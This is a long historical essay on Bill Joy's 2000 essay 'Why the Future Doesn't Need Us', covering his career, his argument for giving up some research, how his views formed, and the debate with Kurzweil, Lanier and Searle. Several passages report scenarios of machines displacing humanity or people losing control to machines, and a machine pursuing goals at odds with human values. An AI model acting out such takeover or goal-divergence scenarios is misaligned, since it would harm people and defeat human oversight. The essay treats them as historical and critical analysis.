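# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us": how he came to write it and how it was received

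## Bill Joy and the argument of his essay

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. Wired magazine published it in its April 2000 issue and, Joy later said, chose the title. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics could cause human extinction within a few decades, and that people should therefore give up some lines of research. He used "robotics" to include intelligent machines, and so what is now called artificial intelligence (AI). Newspapers and television covered the essay widely in the week it appeared, and technologists disputed it for years.

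### The author and the magazine

Joy was 45 and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had helped found in 1982. His account of his career in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) begins in the mid-1970s, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley. He wrote a system for teaching the Pascal language, a text editor called vi and various tools for the Unix operating system, and sent copies to others with similar small computers. The collection grew into Berkeley Unix. So many people wanted it that Joy never finished his doctorate, and he took a job with Darpa, the US military's research agency, putting Berkeley Unix on the Internet. At Sun he co-designed three microprocessor architectures and worked on the programming language Java and on Jini, a system for linking household devices over a network. Three months before the essay came out, the Los Angeles Times (1999) credited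 Java with weakening the hold of Microsoft's Windows and reported that Joy had sketched Jini on a restaurant place mat in Aspen.

Joy also advised the government. The Computing Research Association's (CRA's) *PITAC Overview* dates the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee to February 1997, with Joy and Ken Kennedy of Rice University as its first co-chairs. The White House (1998) described a 26-member body that was to advise on how to speed up the development and adoption of information technology. In its interim report of August 1998, nineteen months before Joy proposed limits on research in March 2000, the committee asked for much more money for fundamental research in computing. Joy was still co-chairman when the committee delivered its full report, PITAC (1999), but PITAC (2000), a letter to the president dated February 2, 2000, lists him as an ordinary member under two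 new chairs.

Joy's background is most of the reason his warning was news. John Markoff (2000) wrote in the New York Times that earlier warnings about runaway technology had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while almost all computer technologists expected technology's benefits to outweigh its harm. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer and a friend of Joy's, told Markoff that few technologists try to look at the whole picture and that most who do are optimists.

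Wired was as unlikely a source for this warning as Joy himself. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, called the magazine a "cheerleader for the digital age" and thought its turn to warning was important and surprising. John Seely Brown was himself chief scientist of Xerox. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, peaked on Friday, March 10, 2000, closing at 5,048.62, up 87.8 percent since the previous October, according to MoneyWeek's *10 March 2000*. The April Wired went on sale the following Monday, when nobody could have known that the market had peaked. A Reuters report on the essay still described an industry riding the boom of a "new economy."

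Markoff's article appeared that same Monday, March 13. He said the essay was 20,000 words long, and other publications repeated the figure, but the text is about 11,000 words, or 12,000 with its notes. Markoff also noticed that Joy had written a second cover story that month, a generally optimistic article called "Digital Wonders" for the March 6 issue of the business magazine Fortune. Asked about this, Joy said that the Fortune article dealt with short-term issues in the computer industry and the Wired article with long-term forces that would be harder to control. The two positions are compatible, since Joy grants in the essay that each step in these technologies looks sensible and useful on its own.

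*Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item in the Colorado press, lists appearances by Joy on NPR, Charlie Rose, CNN, Good Morning America, CNBC, Fox News and Canada's CBC between March 13 and 17. First reactions in the industry were mixed. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime, if at all.

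### The six premises

Joy wrote the essay as the story of his own growing alarm, starting from a chance conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the argument is scattered through it. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion that serves as a sixth:

1. Human-level machines, able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, are feasible by about 2030.
2. People could lose control to such machines, or the machines could displace them.
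3. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviates as GNR, can all yield things that copy themselves, so one accident or one attack can spread.
4. Knowledge alone will put mass destruction within the reach of individuals.
5. Defensive shields will fail, or will be as dangerous as the threat.
6. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic course.

The date in premise 1 comes from a forecast about hardware. Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate, had held for decades, but Joy had expected it to run into physical limits around 2010. In 1999 he heard of rapid progress in molecular electronics, in which single molecules or thin layers of them act as switches or wires, and he concluded that the trend could continue for another thirty years. By 2030 manufacturers could then build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers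 of 2000. A million is about twenty doublings, so the forecast amounts to one doubling every eighteen months. Joy gives very little argument for the step from computing power to intelligence. He assumes that this much power would be enough to realize what Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined, and that it is "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. Yet he also says that in all his years of designing software and chips he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

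Premise 2 rests on two borrowed scenarios. One comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three people. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because machine decisions bring better results, until switching the machines off would be suicide. In the other, Moravec's, robot industries compete for matter, energy and space and drive their prices beyond what humans can pay. Neither scenario requires machines that intend harm. Because Joy quoted Kaczynski with partial approval, he risked being called a Luddite, a name first given to English machine-breakers in the 1810s and used by 2000 for anyone said to oppose technology. He rejected the label and cited his career as evidence against it.

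Premise 3 concerns self-replication, which Joy considered the new element in these dangers. A bomb goes off only once, but a self-replicating thing makes copies that can copy themselves in turn. If the number doubles at each generation, one copy becomes about a billion after thirty generations. Genetic engineering has this ability from the start, because it uses the cell's machinery to reproduce its designs. Nanotechnology would gain it through the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Assemblers would build products, including more assemblers, out of atoms and molecules. Joy thought that a simple laboratory accident could start the "gray goo" scenario, in which such machines escape and consume the living world. He knew runaway copying from his work on computer networks, where at worst it crashed a machine or shut down a service.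 He told Joel Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, that he now feared "a replication attack in the physical world."

Premise 4 is about who could do the damage. Joy told Garreau that the problem would be "rogue individuals" and no longer rogue states. A state that wanted nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs tended to need large operations. Joy expected GNR to remove these obstacles, and coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," or KMD, for mass killing that requires know-how but no rare materials or large facilities. His usual example is the "white plague," after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, builds a disease that kills selectively. Wartime secrecy would not contain the new technologies, because companies,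 not government laboratories, were developing nearly all of them.

This part of the argument doesn't depend on the forecast about robots. A plague doesn't require an intelligent machine, so premises 3 and 4 could be right even if human-level machines never came. Likewise, the drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes doesn't require a lone attacker or a replicator. Joy combines the two threats because he has one remedy for both.

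Joy reaches that remedy by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects escape into space because most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow those who left. He also rejects building defenses, and recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed its promise to cover a whole nation as nonsense. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, to hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replies that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. On genetics and robotics he offers just two sentences, arguing that the technologies are too powerful to shield against in the time available and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the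 technologies themselves. Premise 5 has the weakest support of any step in the essay, and the conclusion depends on it. If a workable defense exists against even one of the three technologies, giving up research on that technology is no longer the only realistic course.

Joy called for relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. His precedent was the unilateral US decision to abandon biological weapons, later reinforced by the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an ethical code for scientists modeled on the Hippocratic oath. He did not list what should be given up. He wrote of technologies that are "too dangerous" and of "certain kinds of knowledge," and a reader cannot tell from the essay which laboratories would have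 to close. Kurzweil responded by proposing "fine-grained relinquishment," which gives up narrow dangerous applications and keeps the wider field.

Joy cites two estimates of the danger but gives none of his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, while Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance." Joy thinks great caution is in order if extinction is even possible, so his case does not depend on either figure.

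On October 2, 1999, five months before the essay appeared, Joy presented half of its argument in a brief talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him. The text came out after the essay, as Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. It includes the millionfold gain in computing power, dated to 2029, and the worry about small groups. Joy thought machines more intelligent than people might well arrive "within the next century," but he gave no earlier date. He did not mention self-replication as the common danger, shields, or any proposal to stop research. He asked only for a discussion of what humanity wants to become.

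### The atomic scientists as a model

In the October talk, Joy also does not mention the physicists who built the first atomic bomb. In the essay, he writes about them for several pages and compares himself and his colleagues with them.

As Joy tells it, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and his colleagues had a good reason to start work on the atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get it first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, but the work went on. At a meeting soon afterwards, some of the physicists suggested stopping. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, then about to be founded, ought to know that atomic weapons existed. Joy finds this "a bit strange" and thinks momentum is a more likely explanation, since the first test, Trinity, was almost ready. The scientists had earlier worried that the explosion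 might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. They still went ahead with the test, even though Oppenheimer had arranged for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. Within a month the United States had bombed two Japanese cities. Plans to place atomic energy under international control failed in 1946, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

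The claim about momentum is Joy's inference, and he cites no document from 1945 to support it. His essay also contains a rival explanation. The war with Japan was still going on when Germany surrendered, and Joy writes that the wish to end it quickly and avoid an invasion weighed heavily on President Truman. He sets this aside as the physicists' motive because Oppenheimer gave a different reason, but he does not accept Oppenheimer's reason either. Momentum may well have played a part, but the episode does not show that it was enough to carry the project by itself. The parallel with GNR depends on its having been enough, because Joy complains that people in his own time are pressing ahead with no enemy to justify it.

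Joy acknowledged other differences between nuclear weapons and the new technologies. In 1945, he wrote, governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work fairly well, and could detect a test by its radioactivity. The new technologies had no such dividing line, and profit and global competition drove their development. These differences make the atomic case more useful for understanding how researchers get carried along than for working out how to stop them.

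While promoting the essay, Joy told Garreau that he meant it to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and Good Morning America introduced him with the same comparison. Virginia Postrel, in Reason's *Joy, to the World*, pointed out that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb or to end research in atomic physics. In the letter, from which Brown and Duguid quote in *The Invisible Future*, Einstein called for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action" by the government. His example is a precedent for Joy's raising an alarm as a scientist, but it doesn't support the remedy Joy proposed.

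The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had met since 1957 to discuss arms control, were a closer model for what Joy hoped to start. He proposed that the American Academy extend its work with Pugwash to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and remarked that the conferences had begun roughly fifteen years too late.

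## How Joy changed his mind between 1989 and 2000

Joy dates his unease to one conversation in the autumn of 1998, and writes that he became "anxiously aware" of the dangers ahead only then. But he also recounts in the essay that he had voiced concern about nanotechnology in 1989, then put the subject aside for most of a decade. He took it up again in the summer of 1999, nearly a year after the conversation.

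### A worry that lapsed

Joy read Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and felt good about what it described. Drexler imagined that control over single atoms would make almost everything cheap and almost any disease curable. Joy felt that if this future was coming, he was under less pressure to solve present problems, and it made little sense to stay up all night working. He enjoyed explaining the idea to people who hadn't heard of it, and gave them a mock homework assignment to create a vampire using nanotechnology and, for extra credit, an antidote.

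In October 1989, when Joy was Sun's vice president for research and development, he spoke at the first broad conference on nanotechnology. About 150 invited scientists and engineers attended the meeting in Palo Alto, which Drexler chaired. Its sponsors included the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for the technology. In the essay, Joy quotes a sentence from his talk as evidence that he was already "acutely aware" of the dangers: "We can't simply do our science and not worry about these ethical issues."

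Other accounts of the talk make it sound more optimistic. The programme, Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, gives its title as "What could we do with a trillion processors?" The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reported in Alcor's newsletter, *Cryonics* (1990), that Joy thought computing power on this scale would help people model physical phenomena and their environment, and so help society make better decisions. Merkle mentions no warning. A later history, Foresight Institute's *1989*, adds that Joy admitted he had trouble imagining what anyone would do with so many processors.

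Joy's quotation of his own remark about ethics is probably accurate. A two-sentence summary could easily leave such a remark out, and he gives a page number for it in the conference proceedings, *Nanotechnology research and perspectives*, which MIT Press published in 1992. His chapter, "The future of computation", is listed among those on medical uses, economic consequences and risks. But the remark is one sentence about ethics in a hopeful talk about computers, and it expresses a much milder concern than a fear of extinction.

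Other speakers dealt with the dangers. Merkle gave the talk on risk and, according to his report in Alcor's newsletter, argued that designers of artificial self-replicating systems must give them no chance to copy themselves or mutate unchecked. He also thought regulation was essential, because irresponsible or malicious people might add dangerous capabilities. The conference where Joy spoke thus covered both runaway replicators and malicious users more than ten years before he made them the center of his essay.

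Joy did so little with them because conversations with physicists, whom he does not name, then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work at all, or at least not any time soon. Enthusiasts weren't promising it soon either; Merkle's report put thorough control of the structure of matter an undefined number of decades away. Joy moved to Colorado, where he had set up a small research group, and turned to the Internet software that became Java and Jini. He doesn't say that anyone answered his ethical concern, which became less urgent once the technology seemed unlikely to arrive soon.

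His public work up to 1998 fits this picture. In August 1998, at most a month or two before the conversation that alarmed him, the presidential committee he co-chaired asked for much more money for computing research. A committee's report is weak evidence of what one of its chairmen privately feared, but the request would be odd from someone who already thought parts of his own field should stop.

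### The bar at Lake Tahoe

The conversation took place at Telecosm, a conference that the technology writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe. Joy and Kurzweil both spoke there. After their sessions, Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from their panel, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that technical progress would accelerate until people became robots or fused with them, and Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious.

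Joy had heard such talk before and had always considered it science fiction. Now he was hearing it described as a near-term possibility by a man he respected for inventing, among other things, the first reading machine for the blind. He writes that he already knew genetic engineering and nanotechnology were giving people the power to remake the world, but the prospect of intelligent robots surprised him. He reports Searle's objection without saying what he thought of it. It hardly mattered for his purposes, since a machine doesn't have to be conscious to take people's place.

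Two other participants confirm parts of the story. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, recalls in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Dembski 2021) that he moderated the discussion of Kurzweil's forthcoming book at Telecosm, and he gives the same place and season as Joy. He remembers that the baseball players Mark McGwire and Sammy Sosa were competing for the home run lead at the time, which would put the conference no later than the end of September, when the regular season finished. He doesn't mention Joy, which would be expected if Joy missed the panel.

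Dembski responded to the discussion with a critical article, "Are We Spiritual Machines?", which the magazine *First Things* published in October 1999. A shortened version later appeared in an anthology of the same name, subtitled *Ray Kurzweil and the Critics of Strong AI*. Like Searle, Dembski doubted that people could become machines at all. Joy, who met the same ideas at the same conference, believed the forecast and disputed only whether anyone should welcome it, a less common position among Kurzweil's critics.

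The other account of the meeting comes from Kurzweil, who said in a 2002 panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, that his dialogue with Joy had started in a bar at Lake Tahoe three and a half years earlier. He and Joy agree on the place and roughly on the date. But Kurzweil also said that Joy's article came out about eight months after the meeting, when the interval was about eighteen months, so his memory is better evidence for the meeting than for the timing of later events.

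Kurzweil also gave a slightly different account of what changed Joy's mind. He said critics had complained that his first book paid too little attention to the dangers of technology, so he decided to cover them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios." In Joy's account, he was shocked by how near intelligent robots were, and the book disturbed him further because he was sure that Kurzweil was understating the risks. Both accounts include the partial preprint of the book that Kurzweil gave Joy in the bar.

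### The passage, the robot book and the dinner

A long quotation in the preprint about people drifting into dependence on machines troubled Joy most. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that Kaczynski wrote it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He found it hard to admit that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

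Joy started handing the book to friends, letting them read the passage before they learned who wrote it, as he had, and watching their reactions. He doesn't report what they said, so this is evidence of how strongly the passage affected him, not of how persuasive others found it. At about the same time he came across Moravec's book *Robot*, which gave him more passages to try out.

Then he flew to Los Angeles just to have dinner with Danny Hillis and his wife, Pati. Joy respected Hillis's knowledge of the information and physical sciences more than anyone else's. Hillis was also used to thinking about the distant future, having started a foundation to build a clock that would run for 10,000 years. Joy showed him the passages, and Hillis answered at once that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. On reflection, Joy was not entirely surprised, because Kurzweil's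 book quotes Hillis as saying that he would accept a body of silicon if it let him live to be 200.

Hillis assumed the forecast was right and disagreed only that it was cause for alarm. By Joy's account, Hillis's answer dealt specifically with humans merging with robots, which was narrower than what Joy had come to worry about. It gave Joy no reason to think that people who did not merge would be safe.

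Joy never says outright that the dinner made him more afraid. But directly after describing it, he recalls Frank Herbert's novel about an engineered plague, which he had read almost twenty years before, and the Borg, the hive of part-robotic creatures in *Star Trek*. He wonders why he had not worried about such things earlier and why other people weren't worrying now. Part of his answer is that people are so used to scientific breakthroughs that they accept new things without question. This reasoning treats Hillis's calm as a symptom of the problem. It is risky because Joy had gone to the best-informed person he knew for a second opinion, and he would surely have taken alarm from Hillis as support for his fears too.

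### Hasslacher's news

In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics had become practical. Hasslacher and another physicist, Stephen Wolfram, had introduced Joy to chaos theory in the early 1980s. Joy says that Hasslacher's report was news to him and, he thinks, to many others, and that it "radically changed" his opinion of nanotechnology.

It also removed an obstacle that Joy had not yet dealt with. When he met Kurzweil, he still expected Moore's law to stop holding around 2010, and Kurzweil's forecast depended on it lasting much longer. So for most of a year, Joy was alarmed by a prediction that he had professional grounds to doubt. Kurzweil's general answer, as Dixon (2000) summarizes it in *Manifest Technology*, was that computing had run into limits before and each time a new technology had taken over, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors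 to chips. Joy doesn't say whether this argument had persuaded him. Hasslacher, a physicist he trusted, was more definite, telling him that a particular successor to the silicon chip would work.

The news had less to do with Drexler's assemblers, since circuits made of molecules don't build things. Joy links the two largely through money. He expected molecular electronics to become very profitable within the decade and to draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology, and he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. He doesn't explain why the physicists of the early 1990s had doubted assemblers, or whether anything Hasslacher told him met their objections. Those physicists had talked him out of nanotechnology before Hasslacher, also a physicist, changed his mind again. This is consistent with his view that the big advances in computing come from physical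 scientists rather than people like himself, but it means he was relying on other people's word both times.

Hasslacher's report led Joy to return to *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years. He was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers, and Drexler's proposed safeguards now struck him as naive. This seems inconsistent with his statement that he had been acutely aware of the dangers in 1989. Perhaps he thought then, in a general way, that scientists should consider ethics, but had no clear idea of what could go wrong. That would also explain the cheerful talk Merkle described.

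### What did the work

Much of the essay consists of things Joy had believed for years. He thought complicated systems produce surprises, and he had learned about complexity during the 1990s from Hillis, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He knew from experience that software is fragile. His respect for limits came from his grandmother, who had worked as a nurse since before the First World War and disapproved of the overuse of antibiotics.

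By comparison, the story contains very little new information. Joy learned from Kurzweil that a serious inventor expected intelligent machines soon, and Moravec's book added a specialist's opinion. Hasslacher told him that the hardware could keep improving. The Kaczynski passage offered an argument about dependence but no facts about what anyone could build, and Joy himself treats it as an example of unintended consequences, which he calls a well-known problem. Herbert's novel can only have made an existing possibility more vivid.

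Of the three technologies, genetic engineering was the closest to practical use but did the least to change Joy's mind. He describes it as already very far along, with about fifty engineered crops approved in the United States, yet he describes no one telling him anything about it that changed his mind. It enters his account through his memory of the novel. He was already worried when he read the recent writing he cites on the subject, an editorial by his friend Amory Lovins and Hunter Lovins and a newspaper column of November 19, 1999.

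Kurzweil got Joy's attention, but Joy's argument depends more on Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics. If Joy hadn't met Kurzweil at Lake Tahoe, he might have welcomed that news as good for a company that sold computers. Without Hasslacher, he would still have been afraid, but he would not have had the forecast of a millionfold gain in computing power by 2030, and he would have had little reason to think that nanotechnology was any closer than it had been in 1990. Both men changed Joy's estimate of how soon these technologies would arrive.

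Kurzweil expected the same things as Joy and looked forward to them, so their earlier arrival doesn't by itself explain Joy's pessimism. In *The Human Machine Merger*, Kurzweil remarked that people sometimes put him and Joy on opposite sides over whether certain technologies are desirable, although the two share a vision of what is coming. Joy traces the difference to his career-long struggle to make software reliable, which led him to think it more than likely that this future would turn out worse than its promoters imagined. He writes that people "tend to overestimate our design abilities." He had long held this view of engineering, but it became frightening only once he thought the machines were near.

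That can't be the whole explanation, since Hillis had spent his own career building complicated computers and was at peace with the prospect. The lesson about software also casts doubt on Joy's timetable, though he applied it only to safety. If engineers overestimate what they can design, they may well be overestimating how soon they can design a machine that thinks.

### How far to trust the account

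Joy was writing about himself for publication, and he had a case to make. A warning from an insider is more persuasive if the insider came to it reluctantly, and a chance meeting in a bar makes a better opening than a gradual change of view about semiconductors. Others simplified the story further. A writer for Reason describes Kurzweil sketching his vision over drinks and Joy responding with the article, as if nothing had happened in between. Dixon calls the exponential rate of change "the wake-up call to Joy." Neither account mentions Hasslacher. Dixon, at least, seems to be working from the essay, which he quotes at length, so his agreement with Joy is not independent evidence.

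Outside sources support Joy's account of the two public events, the 1989 conference and the meeting at Telecosm. Merkle, Dembski and Kurzweil don't mention the physicists' doubts, the dinner in Los Angeles or the conversation with Hasslacher, so the essay's account of these has to be taken as Joy's recollection. Most of his memories were recent, since he was writing a little more than a year after he met Kurzweil and only months after he heard from Hasslacher. He also named people who could have contradicted him. One of them, Hillis, was speaking to Markoff about technologists' optimism by the time the essay came out. His remarks are consistent with Joy's description of him at the dinner, but they don't confirm what he said there.

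Later in 2000, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Casey Walker asked Joy about the technologies and what to do about them. Joy didn't mention Kurzweil, Hillis or Hasslacher, but that means little because Walker didn't ask how he had come to his views. Joy told Walker that a James Bond megalomaniac concerned him less than "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen, although he had dwelt on lone attackers in the essay and in his remarks to Garreau. One would expect an engineer who had spent decades watching systems fail to fear an ordinary project going wrong. To that extent the interview supports what Joy wrote about the influence of his work, although he doesn't bring up software reliability in it.

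Joy's short talk to the American Academy in October 1999 is the best evidence of the order in which his views changed. By then he had met Kurzweil and heard Hasslacher's news, but he did not propose in the talk that anyone stop work. He may already have had the proposal in mind and left it out of so brief a talk. If not, he arrived at relinquishment in the last few months before the essay appeared, and he describes no meeting or piece of news that led him to it. He does name two late influences: the French writer Jacques Attali, who helped him see what he disliked about Kurzweil's dream of near immortality, and a book on ethics by the Dalai Lama. He describes both as helping him think about what people should want from life, but doesn't say that he got the idea of stopping research from either.

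## The forecast of human-level machines by 2030

Joy and Kurzweil both based their dates for human-level machines on the growth of computing power. Kurzweil expected much faster growth than Joy did and said far more about how a fast computer might become intelligent.

### Two forecasts of computing power

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. Silicon chips were the fifth technology in this trend. Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would fail by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth.

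He attributed the curve to feedback, because engineers use computers to design better computers. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. He then assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

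The model assumes that each addition to knowledge improves computers at least as much as the one before. Kurzweil thought this conservative, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. But if good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, the feedback weakens. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil had picked machines that fit his curve. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that adding more machines made the trend clearer.

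Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to technology in general. He opposed Joy's call to give up research, but wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy on feasibility. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so they would take twenty-five years. Twenty-five years have now passed, and no such machines exist. A steady doubling every decade would take about thirty years to produce a century's worth of progress, though Kurzweil also expected the doublings to come faster.

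Joy's forecast was narrower because he extended only Moore's law, at a steady doubling every eighteen months. Growth at that rate until 2010, his earlier stopping point, would have given a factor of about 100. The remaining factor of 10,000 in his millionfold gain came from the two decades he added after hearing about molecular electronics, and it depended on a successor to the silicon chip.

By 2003 Joy was talking as if Moore's law might end well before 2030. Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, interviewed him for Wired after he left Sun. Joy gave Moore's law at least another decade with conventional silicon, enough for a hundredfold gain, and thought it would stop holding "maybe around 2014." He didn't mention molecular electronics. He also said he stood by everything he had written in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 date.

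| Assumption about growth from 2000 | Doublings by 2030 | Gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 18 months, stopping in 2010 | about 7 | about 100 |
| One doubling every 18 months, stopping in 2014 | about 9 | about 650 |
| One doubling every 18 months until 2030 | 20 | about 1 million |
| Accelerating growth until 2030 | about 30 | about 1 billion |

The last row is calculated from the formula Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines. It puts his forecast for 2030 at about a thousand times Joy's.

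### From computing power to intelligence

By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, Joy's machine of 2030 would have fallen short of human computing power. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 20 million billion calculations per second. In a talk transcribed in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec put the computers of 2000 at a thousand MIPS, or a billion instructions per second. Joy's machine would be a million times as fast, which is one-twentieth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. The shortfall matters little, because at one doubling every eighteen months engineers would make it up in six or seven years. Moravec also needed less power than Kurzweil, since he proposed to replace a few hundred neurons at a time with the most efficient code for the same job.

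Kurzweil thought hardware was the easier half of the problem. He said in Edge's *The Singularity* that many observers accepted his forecast of computing power but that his forecast of the software was more controversial. He repeatedly said that enough computing power was necessary but not sufficient, and he proposed ways to develop the software. His favorite was to copy the brain. Researchers would first slice and scan a frozen brain layer by layer, and later send robots the size of blood cells through the vessels of a living one. In his 2008 Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he predicted that people would largely have mastered the software of intelligence by 2029.

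He also described a second route, in which engineers would train large neural networks (programs loosely modeled on networks of brain cells) to understand language. He thought computers would be able to read by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

Joy proposed no route to human-level machines. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, replied that machines were already getting smarter, and cited conversations he had held with a German speaker through translation software. He added, correctly, that a technology can be dangerous well below human level, which supports Joy's alarm but not his 2030 date.

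### Consciousness and bad software

Searle's objection doesn't affect the date, because he granted for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. In his review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, he denied only that they would understand what they were doing. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second, but it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces. Searle imagined a man in a locked room who doesn't know chess. The man receives strings of symbols, looks each one up in a rule book, and passes back whatever the book prescribes. With a good enough book he will win games and still understand nothing about chess. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a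 pizza.

Kurzweil answered in The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of a system and that the whole system understands, just as Kurzweil understands English though none of his neurons does. Searle replied that the whole system is no more able than the man to get from the symbols to their meaning.

In 2014 Searle applied his Chinese room argument to the danger that superintelligent computers might rise up and kill people. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as writing that this is "not a real danger" because such computers have no motivation and no agency. Searle agreed that only behavior matters when a computer flies an airplane or plays chess, but he argued that a malicious machine would need real malice and so would have to be conscious. An essay published by Oxford University Press replies that this conclusion doesn't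 follow even if the Chinese room argument is sound.

Searle's example of Deep Blue counts against his argument, because the machine beat Kasparov without wanting to win. In AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of goals that don't quite match human values, whether or not the machines are conscious. Joy's fears didn't depend on malice either. Consciousness matters much more to Kurzweil's hopes, because anyone who moved into a machine that turned out not to be conscious would have died.

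In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked the forecast itself. He accepted that a computer a million times as fast might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but denied that software would keep up. Ten years earlier his laptop had needed an hour to index its files, while his new one, though faster in every respect, had to run overnight. Doubling the size of a problem usually makes the work take much more than twice as long, and when some parts of a system improve faster than others, the slow parts hold up the rest. Large programs also fill up with old code that fits badly with the new. Lanier called all this "brittleness," meaning that software breaks before it bends.

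Joy shared Lanier's low opinion of software but drew the opposite conclusion. Lanier, who answered Joy by name, thought bad software was humanity's best protection, because nobody would manage to write the programs the disaster scenarios required. Joy feared that people would build the machines anyway and that they would go wrong. Lanier is right only if software has to be reliable before it can be intelligent. Joy gave no reason to doubt this, but Lanier still needed to argue for it, because people are intelligent without being reliable.

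In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil argued that software was improving. In 1985 a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 one with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. That is a 32-fold gain over thirty years, so by his own numbers programmers would fall far behind the hardware. He therefore needed an approach that didn't require people to program intelligence line by line. He argued that neural networks and similar methods organize themselves and can produce complex behavior that their designers didn't foresee, without the brittleness of explicit rules.

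### The Stanford symposium

Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec debated in person on April 1, 2000, less than three weeks after the essay came out. They spoke at a free public symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, convened by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, estimates the audience at 700 to 800. Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He wanted to discuss what intelligent machines would mean, not whether a machine could be conscious, so nobody was there to argue Searle's side.

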